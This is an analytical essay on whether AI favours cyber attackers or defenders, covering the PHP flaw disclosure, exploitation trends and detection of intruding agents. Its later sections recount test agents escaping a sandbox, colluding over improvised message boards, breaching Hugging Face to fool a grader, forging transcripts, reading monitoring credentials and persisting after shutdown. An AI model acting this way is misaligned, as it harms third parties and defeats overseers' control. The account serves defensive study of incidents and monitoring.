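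There may be no single balance between attack and defence for AI to shift. Slayton thinks people can assess the balance only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. A tool that strengthens one party's defence can also weaken another's. For example, a country that vaccinates its own people against a disease and keeps the vaccine secret is safer from that disease, but it can also release the disease at less risk to itself, which leaves its neighbours worse off.

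*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (CSET, Georgetown University, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. It concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to help defence either way. That is fair advice for choosing which security tools to fund, but anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights still has to guess whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

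### What a well-behaved majority can buy

Having far more well-behaved AI systems than rogue ones will not protect anyone if nearly all the well-behaved ones are doing other work. Suppose the well-behaved systems have 99 per cent of the world's computing power and use 1 per cent of it for defence, while rogue agents have the rest and use all of it for attack. Defence and attack would then have about equal computing power. If the well-behaved systems used 10 per cent, they would have roughly a tenfold advantage. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, recommends always reserving a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power for safety research, monitoring and limiting harm.

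Defenders gain the most from their numbers when they can share their work. A fix for a widely used program needs to be written only once, and everyone who installs it benefits. But a shared fix won't protect a company's own passwords, settings and staff. Each company may have to protect these itself, so even a large total budget can leave each one with very little.

Running more copies of an AI system can also make up for some lack of ability, but only on problems that the system can sometimes solve. If each search by a modest system has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a given flaw, 44 searches have a 99 per cent chance of finding it. But if five of the 100 flaws are too subtle for that system, no number of searches will find them. An attacker whose stronger system has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of those five has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one.

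*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* goes further and claims that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, so weak systems can't protect people from strong ones. The essay compares this with computer security, where defenders and hackers need much the same knowledge. But it says the claim may be too strong and gives formal verification as an exception. Engineers used this method to prove mathematically that the small operating-system core seL4 is free of certain kinds of flaw, which takes very different skills from hacking. Air filters are another exception, since removing a pathogen from the air doesn't require the ability to design one.

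Superior ability doesn't guarantee protection either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very good system for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker system helped to design. Once nobody can get much better, the leaders lose their advantage and the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. In the simple model of software, it favours defence, because both sides know about every flaw and defenders can remove them all. In biology, many people could be able to make a disease that nobody can cure.

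### Evidence that should change minds

The dispute over software is the easiest to test. Researchers could take a program that changes only through repairs, have an AI model search it for flaws, fix what it finds, and repeat with stronger models. If each new model finds fewer serious flaws, defenders are approaching saturation, and pessimists should worry less about flaws in that kind of program. If the number doesn't fall, optimists should accept that saturation is far away.

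Overlap between searches also roughly indicates how many flaws remain. If two independent searchers find 50 flaws each and 25 are the same, they have found 75 of probably about 100. If 45 are the same, they have found 55 of probably about 56. But similar models may miss the same flaws, in which case the true total would be higher.

Tabarrok's thesis is harder to test, because a few quiet years are weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, ten years without one would be about 90 per cent likely, and even at 10 per cent a year the figure would be 35 per cent. An attack in which a small group did damage that once only a state could do would be strong evidence against his thesis. Ordinary losses would give earlier evidence, especially if, after strong open-weight models came out, they rose much faster than the value of what people keep online.

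Exercises could test whether greater numbers make up for lower ability. Researchers could set a strong attacking system against a weaker defender with ten or a hundred times the computing power. If the extra power stopped helping beyond a certain gap in ability, well-behaved systems would need to keep the gap smaller than that, however many of them there were.

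## Finding software flaws against fixing them

Counting the flaws each side finds leaves out most of what happens to a flaw afterwards. The finder usually tells the software's maker privately. The maker then writes and publishes a patch, which the owners of affected machines may or may not install. Attackers can exploit the flaw at any point. It is called a zero-day if they exploit it before a patch exists, and an n-day if they exploit it later on machines that haven't been updated. AI can speed up every stage, but finding a flaw takes only a model and a computer, while getting a fix onto millions of machines requires many people to cooperate.

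The clearest example from 2026 is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. An attacker could use either one to take over a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers published patches on 21 October.

### Discovery

AI models went from showing some promise at hacking to completing whole intrusions in about three years. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) dates the first attempts to 2023, when most models had little ability and were awkward to connect to other tools. By 2025 some prototypes matched junior penetration testers, who break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weak points. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on an undefended company network.

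Anthropic also claimed that its Mythos Preview model could find thousands of zero-days in the major operating systems and browsers. It limited public access to the model and gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic uses "zero-day" loosely to mean any flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, whether or not anyone has attacked it, so its figure isn't comparable with counts of zero-days that attackers have actually used. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it.

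The flaws that AI finds seem to be worse than average. Google's threat researchers judged that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). But the researchers think this is largely because of where people point the tools. People who pay for an AI search will aim it at sensitive infrastructure, where they would probably find worse flaws by hand too.

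AI made a real difference in the PHP case. The PHP Foundation had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but could find neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July at the Foundation's request. By 11 August, 12 days later, a Calif researcher had found an exploitable flaw.

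Calif's exploits still relied partly on the firm's own expertise, and one of its researchers, Ryan Austin, cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", according to WIRED reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. But OpenAI's account of the response, *Patch the Planet*, says the security firm Wiz found both flaws independently. If two teams using AI can find the same flaws within weeks of each other, a malicious team probably can too.

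AI may have helped defenders here, because they found the flaws before attackers did. It may also be true, as Tom's Hardware suggests, that without AI nobody might ever have been able to exploit the flaws, so they would have stayed harmless. PHP's users would have been safest if models had never developed this ability. But once such models exist, defenders are better off using them than waiting for an attacker to do so, and that is the only comparison that matters for deciding how to respond to them.

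### Writing and checking a patch

Calif needed 12 days to find an exploitable flaw in PHP, and users waited another 71 days for the patch. OpenAI attributed the delay to the complexity of the repair, which required major changes to PHP's engine. At the short end of AISI's estimate, open-weight models catch up with a new closed model in four months. If defenders started searching on the day the closed model appeared, a search and repair as long as PHP's would take 83 days and leave under six weeks for everyone to install the patch.

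AI can write patches too. The best test so far is the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. Together the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task, which is tiny compared with an engineer's salary. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Repair lagged behind discovery in both cases, though not by much.

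A contest patch has to pass the contest's tests, however, while a patch for PHP has to work on millions of websites that depend on its present behaviour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects the best published scores on several tests. Agents completed 79 per cent of the ordinary bug repairs in one test but only 22 per cent of the security repairs in another. These scores are out of date because they predate the models of spring 2026, but the gap between small repairs and work that requires understanding a whole project will probably last longer.

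Checking reports of flaws may become a worse bottleneck than writing fixes. Anyone can ask a model for a hundred convincing reports, and maintainers have to investigate each one to find out whether it is real. Suppose, for illustration, that a report costs $1 to generate and $150 of an engineer's time to check, and that five in a hundred are real. A hundred reports would then cost the sender $100 and the maintainers $15,000, or $3,000 for each real flaw. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, so in practice the five real flaws would wait in a queue behind false reports.

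Something like this happened after the PHP disclosure. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, summarising a Google report of November 2026, describes masses of non-working AI-written exploits for the PHP flaws, each of which gave defenders more to check. A security team can't know that an exploit fails without testing it.

A malicious patch, which makes a helpful repair but also introduces a new flaw, is harder to deal with than a false report. The attacker needs to hide only one flaw, while the reviewer has to understand everything the change might affect. An AI agent could submit such patches to thousands of projects under different names. If reviewers respond by trusting only people they know, they also turn away honest newcomers and honest AI systems, whose help they need.

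AI can also do some of the checking. If a $1 filter rejected 90 per cent of the false reports in the example and kept all the real ones, the cost per real flaw would fall from $3,000 to about $460. In future cases, OpenAI plans to have its strongest models attack each draft patch, looking for ways round it and for similar flaws nearby. Maintainers could also require each report to include an exploit that their computers can run automatically in isolation, which would shift much of the work back to the sender. None of this works as well for malicious patches, because no automatic test can show that a change has no hidden effects.

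### Telling the right people first

A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can work out what flaw it fixes by comparing the program before and after the repair. AI makes that comparison quick and easy. Between a patch's release and its installation, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs to understand only the change, while each defender has to install it on machines that are in use.

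Maintainers therefore try to warn important users before they publish. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed after the PHP response:

1. The maintainers and their partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
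3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plan is settled, the maintainers warn a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. After publication, the partners issue guidance and keep helping people install the patch.

Which organisations hear about a flaw early would depend on how many others they protect, how long they need to act and whether they can keep a secret. Telling a hospital network early protects its patients, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 recipients has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent. With 200 recipients, the chance is about 87 per cent.

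The PHP secret leaked without any involvement from AI. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a self-employed consultant posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News because his contact had assured him there was no embargo. Others leaked too, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. The software company Chainguard then published its fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive defended the decision, saying he had consulted several other researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not just customers.

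The head start still helped. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large number of websites, switched on protection for all its customers about nine hours before the public announcement, according to The Vanguard USA. It saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions soon after. One company can put this kind of filter in front of a huge number of sites at once, which helps when most of their owners are asleep, but the filter doesn't repair the underlying flaw.

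### Machines that nobody updates

AI helps least with installing fixes, which depends on whether anybody is responsible for the machine. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes the computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz, who expects a long tail of embedded installations "that will never be patched". These are copies of PHP inside other products, whose owners may not know they have it. The PHP project had also stopped supporting version 8.1 and earlier. It released minimal fixes for three of those versions, useful mainly to people who can build PHP from source code.

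An organisation that can't patch a system can take it offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider this, and The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) reports similar advice from America's National Security Agency. The British government took 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied the updates. Disconnecting works well for a website that people can do without for a day but less well for a hospital's records, and it doesn't help with a machine its owner has forgotten.

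Neglected machines matter even if they contain nothing valuable, because a rogue agent could run copies of itself on them or use them to get into better-protected networks. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter through barely maintained components and then move into more sensitive systems. Until recently, such machines were partly protected because they were too obscure to be worth an expert's time, but cheap agents remove that protection.

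OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to get back into systems that they own or are authorised to manage, and patch them from inside. It also sketched an eventual system that would continuously scan the whole internet and either alert a site's owner or repair the site. It is hard to think of anything else that would work for machines that nobody looks after. But a system that can enter and alter every vulnerable machine would be a very valuable target for attackers, and a bad automatic repair could break more machines than a hacker would. It seems sensible to start with an organisation's own equipment, where consent isn't in doubt.

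Money can help organisations that know they have a problem. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its set of cyber security capabilities, mainly for organisations with few security resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The value of this access will depend on how many repairs it leads to, because a small water company that receives a free list of its flaws still needs someone to fix them.

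### What attackers did in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The table gives the counts of exploited flaws reported in Help Net Security and in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Its monthly figures for high-risk flaws are averages calculated from Google's totals of 28 for 2025 and 75 for the first eight months of 2026.

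| Flaws that attackers exploited | Monthly average, 2025 | Monthly average, January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| High-risk flaws | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The most alarming figure in the press was the 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly average of 11 includes August, and the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, barely more than in 2025. Google's yearly totals were also fairly flat, at 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026). So before August there was little sign that AI had produced a wave of zero-days.

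August was probably more than random noise. If zero-days arrived independently at the rate of the other seven months, fewer than one month in a thousand would have 22 or more. They don't arrive independently, though, because one group of attackers may use several flaws in a single campaign, and one software company may announce many at once. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Google's researchers warn that such events easily sway the monthly counts, because attackers use only about one in 431 disclosed flaws. A few more months at 20 or above would be much better evidence than August alone.

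Most of the growth in exploitation came from n-days. The total rose by 7.5 a month, and zero-days account for only about three of those. This fits the idea that attackers use AI to turn published patches into attacks, but Google's researchers say only that this "is possible". More disclosures could also produce the same pattern by giving attackers more flaws to choose from. The researchers attribute a rise in high-risk disclosures to a wider range of affected companies and the timing of those companies' announcements.

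Individual cases give firmer evidence of what AI did. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit targeted a popular administration tool. Clues to the use of AI included textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had made up (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The criminals planned to use the exploit widely, but their errors probably hindered them. Google had the tool's maker fix the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack (Google, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*).

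Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes a more autonomous operation. The group's analysts found an exposed server running AI agents that studied newly published patches, worked out what each had repaired and attacked websites without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) says the agents discovered flaws independently, which is partly accurate, but they started from the makers' patches. A site that had installed each patch promptly would have been a poor target. IT-Administrator adds that attacks by such agents have so far been easy to notice, because they generate odd traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code.

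Other cases are mixed. When two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, became public in August, researchers had working AI-made exploits within a day, according to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026). Four days after the disclosure, an attacker who had probably used AI targeted hundreds of organisations. In February, attackers also took four days to exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI research agent had discovered that flaw for defenders, and Google's account contains no evidence that the attackers used AI.

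Four days is only slightly faster than the average in 2023, when AI models could do little hacking by themselves. Mandiant, Google's incident-response division, put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. Most of the fall therefore came before AI could have caused it. AI may instead be changing how many flaws attackers can exploit that quickly, and how many organisations they can attack at once.

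The millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws did surprisingly little visible damage at first. Amazon's security researchers said attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly, but the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, and Austin thought exploitation didn't yet look widespread. Amazon may have been describing attempts rather than successful attacks. Quiet intrusions take time to discover, so those first three days can't show that the response worked.

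### Teaching defenders' agents to attack

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build agents that can attack. For years, they say, a shortage of skilled people protected most organisations, because an expert's time was too expensive to spend on a small target. An attack is worthwhile only if

p × V > C,

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. If an expert's attempt costs $2,000 and a success brings in $10,000, the expert has to succeed more than one time in five. If an agent's attempt costs $5, one success in 2,000 is enough. The agent can be a rather bad hacker and still make money.

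In their view, the usual safeguards don't remove this threat, because an attacker can run an open-weight model without them. They conclude that defenders need to know what such agents would do before criminals run them. They want tests that cover a whole attack, and agents trained to find flaws in real software. These agents would attack only inside audited simulations, and developers would pass the findings on to other agents that can only defend.

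The PHP case supports them. Maintainers had known of the underlying flaw for two years, but a full repair came only after someone showed that an attacker could use it. Showing which flaws are exploitable also helps defenders cope with 10,000 disclosures a month. If attackers use about one in 431, a defender who can pick out the likely ones can fix a few dozen urgently and leave the rest for the next routine update.

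Defenders would also have to use such agents very widely to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose a $5 agent can break into 1 per cent of organisations, which is twenty times the share it needs to break even. Any organisation can run a similar agent against itself first and repair what it finds, but the attack remains profitable until more than 95 per cent of the vulnerable organisations have done so. Even an excellent testing agent, if only large companies used it, would protect those companies but leave attacks on other organisations profitable.

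Keeping the attacking agents inside the simulation is also difficult, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face during such a test. It is doubtful, too, whether agents can be limited to defence, because anyone who steals an agent's report of the most urgent flaw learns where to attack. Such an agent could still be safer than a full attacking agent if it never produced a working exploit, but a capable model could presumably write one from the report.

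Happe and colleagues are less optimistic about spreading these tools. They expect the short-term effect to favour attackers, even if cheap testing eventually brings decent security to organisations that could never afford it. Google's Francis deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects, like Buterin, that searching code before release will eventually favour defenders, but he too sees a "critical window of risk" before then. Both forecasts are reasons to give attacking agents to maintainers and hosting companies, who can protect many people at once, before selling them to everybody, but they don't justify defenders doing without the agents while criminals use them.

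### The trend that would settle it

Two delays determine how much damage a disclosed flaw can do: E, the number of days from the publication of a patch to the first large-scale attack, and h, the number of days owners take to update half of the machines still unpatched. As with the adaptation buffer, the share of machines still unpatched when the attack begins is 2^(−E/h), so it stays the same if attackers and defenders speed up by the same factor.

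| Time to update half the remaining machines | Open to an attack after 30 days | After 4 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Under 0.1% | 25% | 71% |
| 30 days | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 1 year | 94% | 99% | 99.8% |

Faster attacks now do the most harm to organisations that update quickly. If attackers cut their delay from four days to one, a group that updates half its remaining vulnerable machines every two days would go from 25 to 71 per cent exposed. A group that takes a year to update half was almost completely exposed already, so attackers' speed hardly matters to it, and almost all its possible improvement would come from updating faster. Machines that nobody ever updates stay vulnerable, so someone has to replace or disconnect them.

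Researchers could track E/h every quarter for serious flaws in a fixed list of widely used programs. The list must be fixed because AI changes which flaws people report, and many reports of minor flaws could distort the average in either direction. If the ratio rose for a year or two while strong open-weight models spread, defenders would be outpacing attackers on known flaws. If it kept falling even among organisations with good automatic updates, the pessimists would be right about software in actual use.

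That measurement misses zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. For these, the useful figures are how long attackers know about a flaw before the software's maker does, and how long the maker then takes to release a patch. PHP's 71 days would be far too slow if attackers already knew about the flaw. If AI cut such repair times to a week, and monthly zero-days fell back below ten while disclosures stayed high, that would be good evidence that defenders were finding the dangerous flaws first. PHP hasn't reached that point. Network Security Magazine's *PHP Fixes 7 Critical Flaws* reports that PHP's next set of releases repaired seven more critical flaws, including one that had affected servers with all of October's patches.

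## How well defenders detected and stopped intruding agents in 2026

Some flaws will always be unfixed when an attacker arrives, so defenders also have to notice intruders and remove them. The best evidence on how well they do this against AI agents comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Both companies have published detailed accounts. OpenAI also let outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying what the agents did and why. The researchers came from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

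### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent, according to the outside researchers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

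OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and let many agents work for days. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could still install software from a shared internal package server, which gave them a possible way out of the sandbox and a place to find one another.

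About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistence was risky on impossible tasks because the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved.

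### Warnings from May to July

Agents had been misusing the package server for two months before the attack. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using both the notes and the forbidden internet connection, but the misuse continued into June.

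On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning of the research network. Staff correctly traced the scanning to agents that were using the server as a message board and to move around the network, but the on-call responders decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this decision.

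The agents then gave themselves away by accident. On 4 July they used the server so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigating the crash found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, replaced it with a clean one and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the clean server had started up, agents were back on the internet. (All times here are in UTC.)

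Staff may have let the test run in June because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Scanning a network looks like part of the exercise, so it is hard to tell when a test has gone badly wrong. The same alarm would be easier to interpret in most companies, where no ordinary program should be scanning the network.

The attacker's dilemma helps defenders only if someone acts on the alarms. In the earlier example of 20 steps with a 10 per cent chance of detection at each, defenders who acted on only one alarm in five would stop the agent 33 per cent of the time instead of 88 per cent. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' misbehaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but took strong action only the third time, a delay that better sensors would not have prevented.

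### From a message board to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted on the new package server to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

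The agents worked out within hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right answer to any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag, so they didn't submit these answers. They attacked a real company largely to learn how to fool that grader. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score at once by submitting the flags they had calculated.

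The agents organised themselves fairly well. One with an unusually large budget issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. They took an interest in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other test runs, with clues about the grader. In a technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded instead that they wanted to steal the solutions. The first explanation, from Wijk and colleagues, is probably the better one, because they had the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions, while a victim normally sees only the actions.

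On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Early the next morning, a Saturday, it uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secret information. That afternoon another agent ran commands on those servers, and in under 13 hours the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face had helped them through an ordinary mistake, giving one shared account administrator rights on several clusters, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze.

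Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents on the message board before the attack took part in it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they wanted to help their peers and expected the results to be useful. At least one agent refused because it judged another agent's behaviour malicious, according to an extract in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One documented refusal among hundreds of participants is a bad sign for any plan that relies on copies of a model to stop one another from misbehaving.

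The agents did little damage given how much access they had. They copied private source code, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software it offers the public. Agents trying to cause harm could have done far more with the same access, since many organisations build products on what they download from Hugging Face.

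### Who noticed, and what ended it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. It uses language models to sort its security warnings, and a combination of warnings revealed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This AI-assisted defence succeeded, but slowly. noze reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but that nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July. Their last recorded action came 46 hours after they first ran commands on its servers, and most of those hours fell on a weekend. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

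The attack was already fading, for unexplained reasons, when Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all 11 of the main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the agents, since they had not been discussing any shared deadline, but don't know what the process was. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

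OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attackers had reached its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged strange activity inside the company's network. The following day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, which it had already done. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), that was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

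| What the agents did | Date of action | Date of detection | Who or what detected it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left notes and reached the internet through OpenAI's package server | 12 to 26 May | About 26 May | An OpenAI team | Nothing at the time |
| Took administrator control of the server | 26 June | 27 June (network scan), 5 July (takeover) | Monitoring alarms, the second after a crash | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
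| Reached the internet again through the new server | 8 July | 19 to 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | OpenAI blocked outgoing connections on 20 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted alarms | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| Retook control of OpenAI's server and spread into its research systems | 13 to 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |

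Eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI says the activity behind this alarm was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out that it was responsible.

OpenAI was also slow to act on the alarm, which went off at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, which might have let them silence later alarms.

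Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model from the one that carried out the earlier break-in. They found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator control. Responders then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, but it found another version still running on 29 July. Removing agents from machines that belong to hundreds of strangers would presumably be much harder, since OpenAI was switching off its own models on its own machines.

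Hugging Face bore most of the consequences of OpenAI's decision on 27 June. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under America's main anti-hacking law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet. One of his readers answers that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the law wasn't written for. If that is right, this gap in the law is worth closing, because a developer that had to pay for the damage would have a stronger reason to stop a test at the first alarm.

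### Investigating with AI

Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, too many for people to study quickly. Its own AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days and found things that a simple search would have missed. The attackers had scrambled much of their traffic, and noze reports that decoding it revealed four times as many stolen secrets as an ordinary search of the logs.

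The first models Hugging Face tried refused to work with real attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it. The episode supports the case for open-weight models, but only modestly, because companies that sell closed models could solve much of the problem by approving security teams before an emergency.

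The outside investigators depended on AI too. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and although Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, they could not rule that out. Defenders who use the same model as the intruder may often face this problem, so it would be sensible to have a different company's model check the work.

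The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. According to OpenAI, the agents were mostly trying to deceive automated graders, and there was little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers.

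The outside investigation offers little evidence of how well the defenders did. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, and its researchers stand by their conclusions, but the dates of OpenAI's alarms and decisions come mainly from OpenAI's own account. A commenter on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that America's transport accident investigators have, by law if companies won't agree to it. That seems reasonable for an incident in which one company's test damaged another company.

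OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is believable because the agents wrote openly about cheating and didn't seem to expect a grader to read their reasoning. But it is easier to catch an attack after studying it, and a model might write less if it learned to expect a reader.

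OpenAI has also changed its rules for responders. It now aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they should pause the activity. These rules could have saved more than four hours on 19 July. It is less clear that they would have helped on 27 June, when responders knew what the agents were doing and thought it acceptable.

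### Other intrusions, decoys and defensive agents

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also overstepped their limits. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, and models from Meta and Google intruded into systems during tests by the security company Irregular. In June there was an intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own. Wijk and colleagues report that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Tests are a common setting for this behaviour, perhaps because developers remove safeguards there and give agents strong reasons to keep trying.

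Decoys may be a cheap way to catch such agents. A decoy is a fake password, server or similar item that no legitimate user has reason to use, so any use of it raises an alarm. The security company Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for humans. This is a vendor's result and needs independent confirmation. If it holds, and responses to each decoy are independent, an AI agent that comes across three decoys has about a 99 per cent chance of falling for at least one, compared with 75 per cent for a human.

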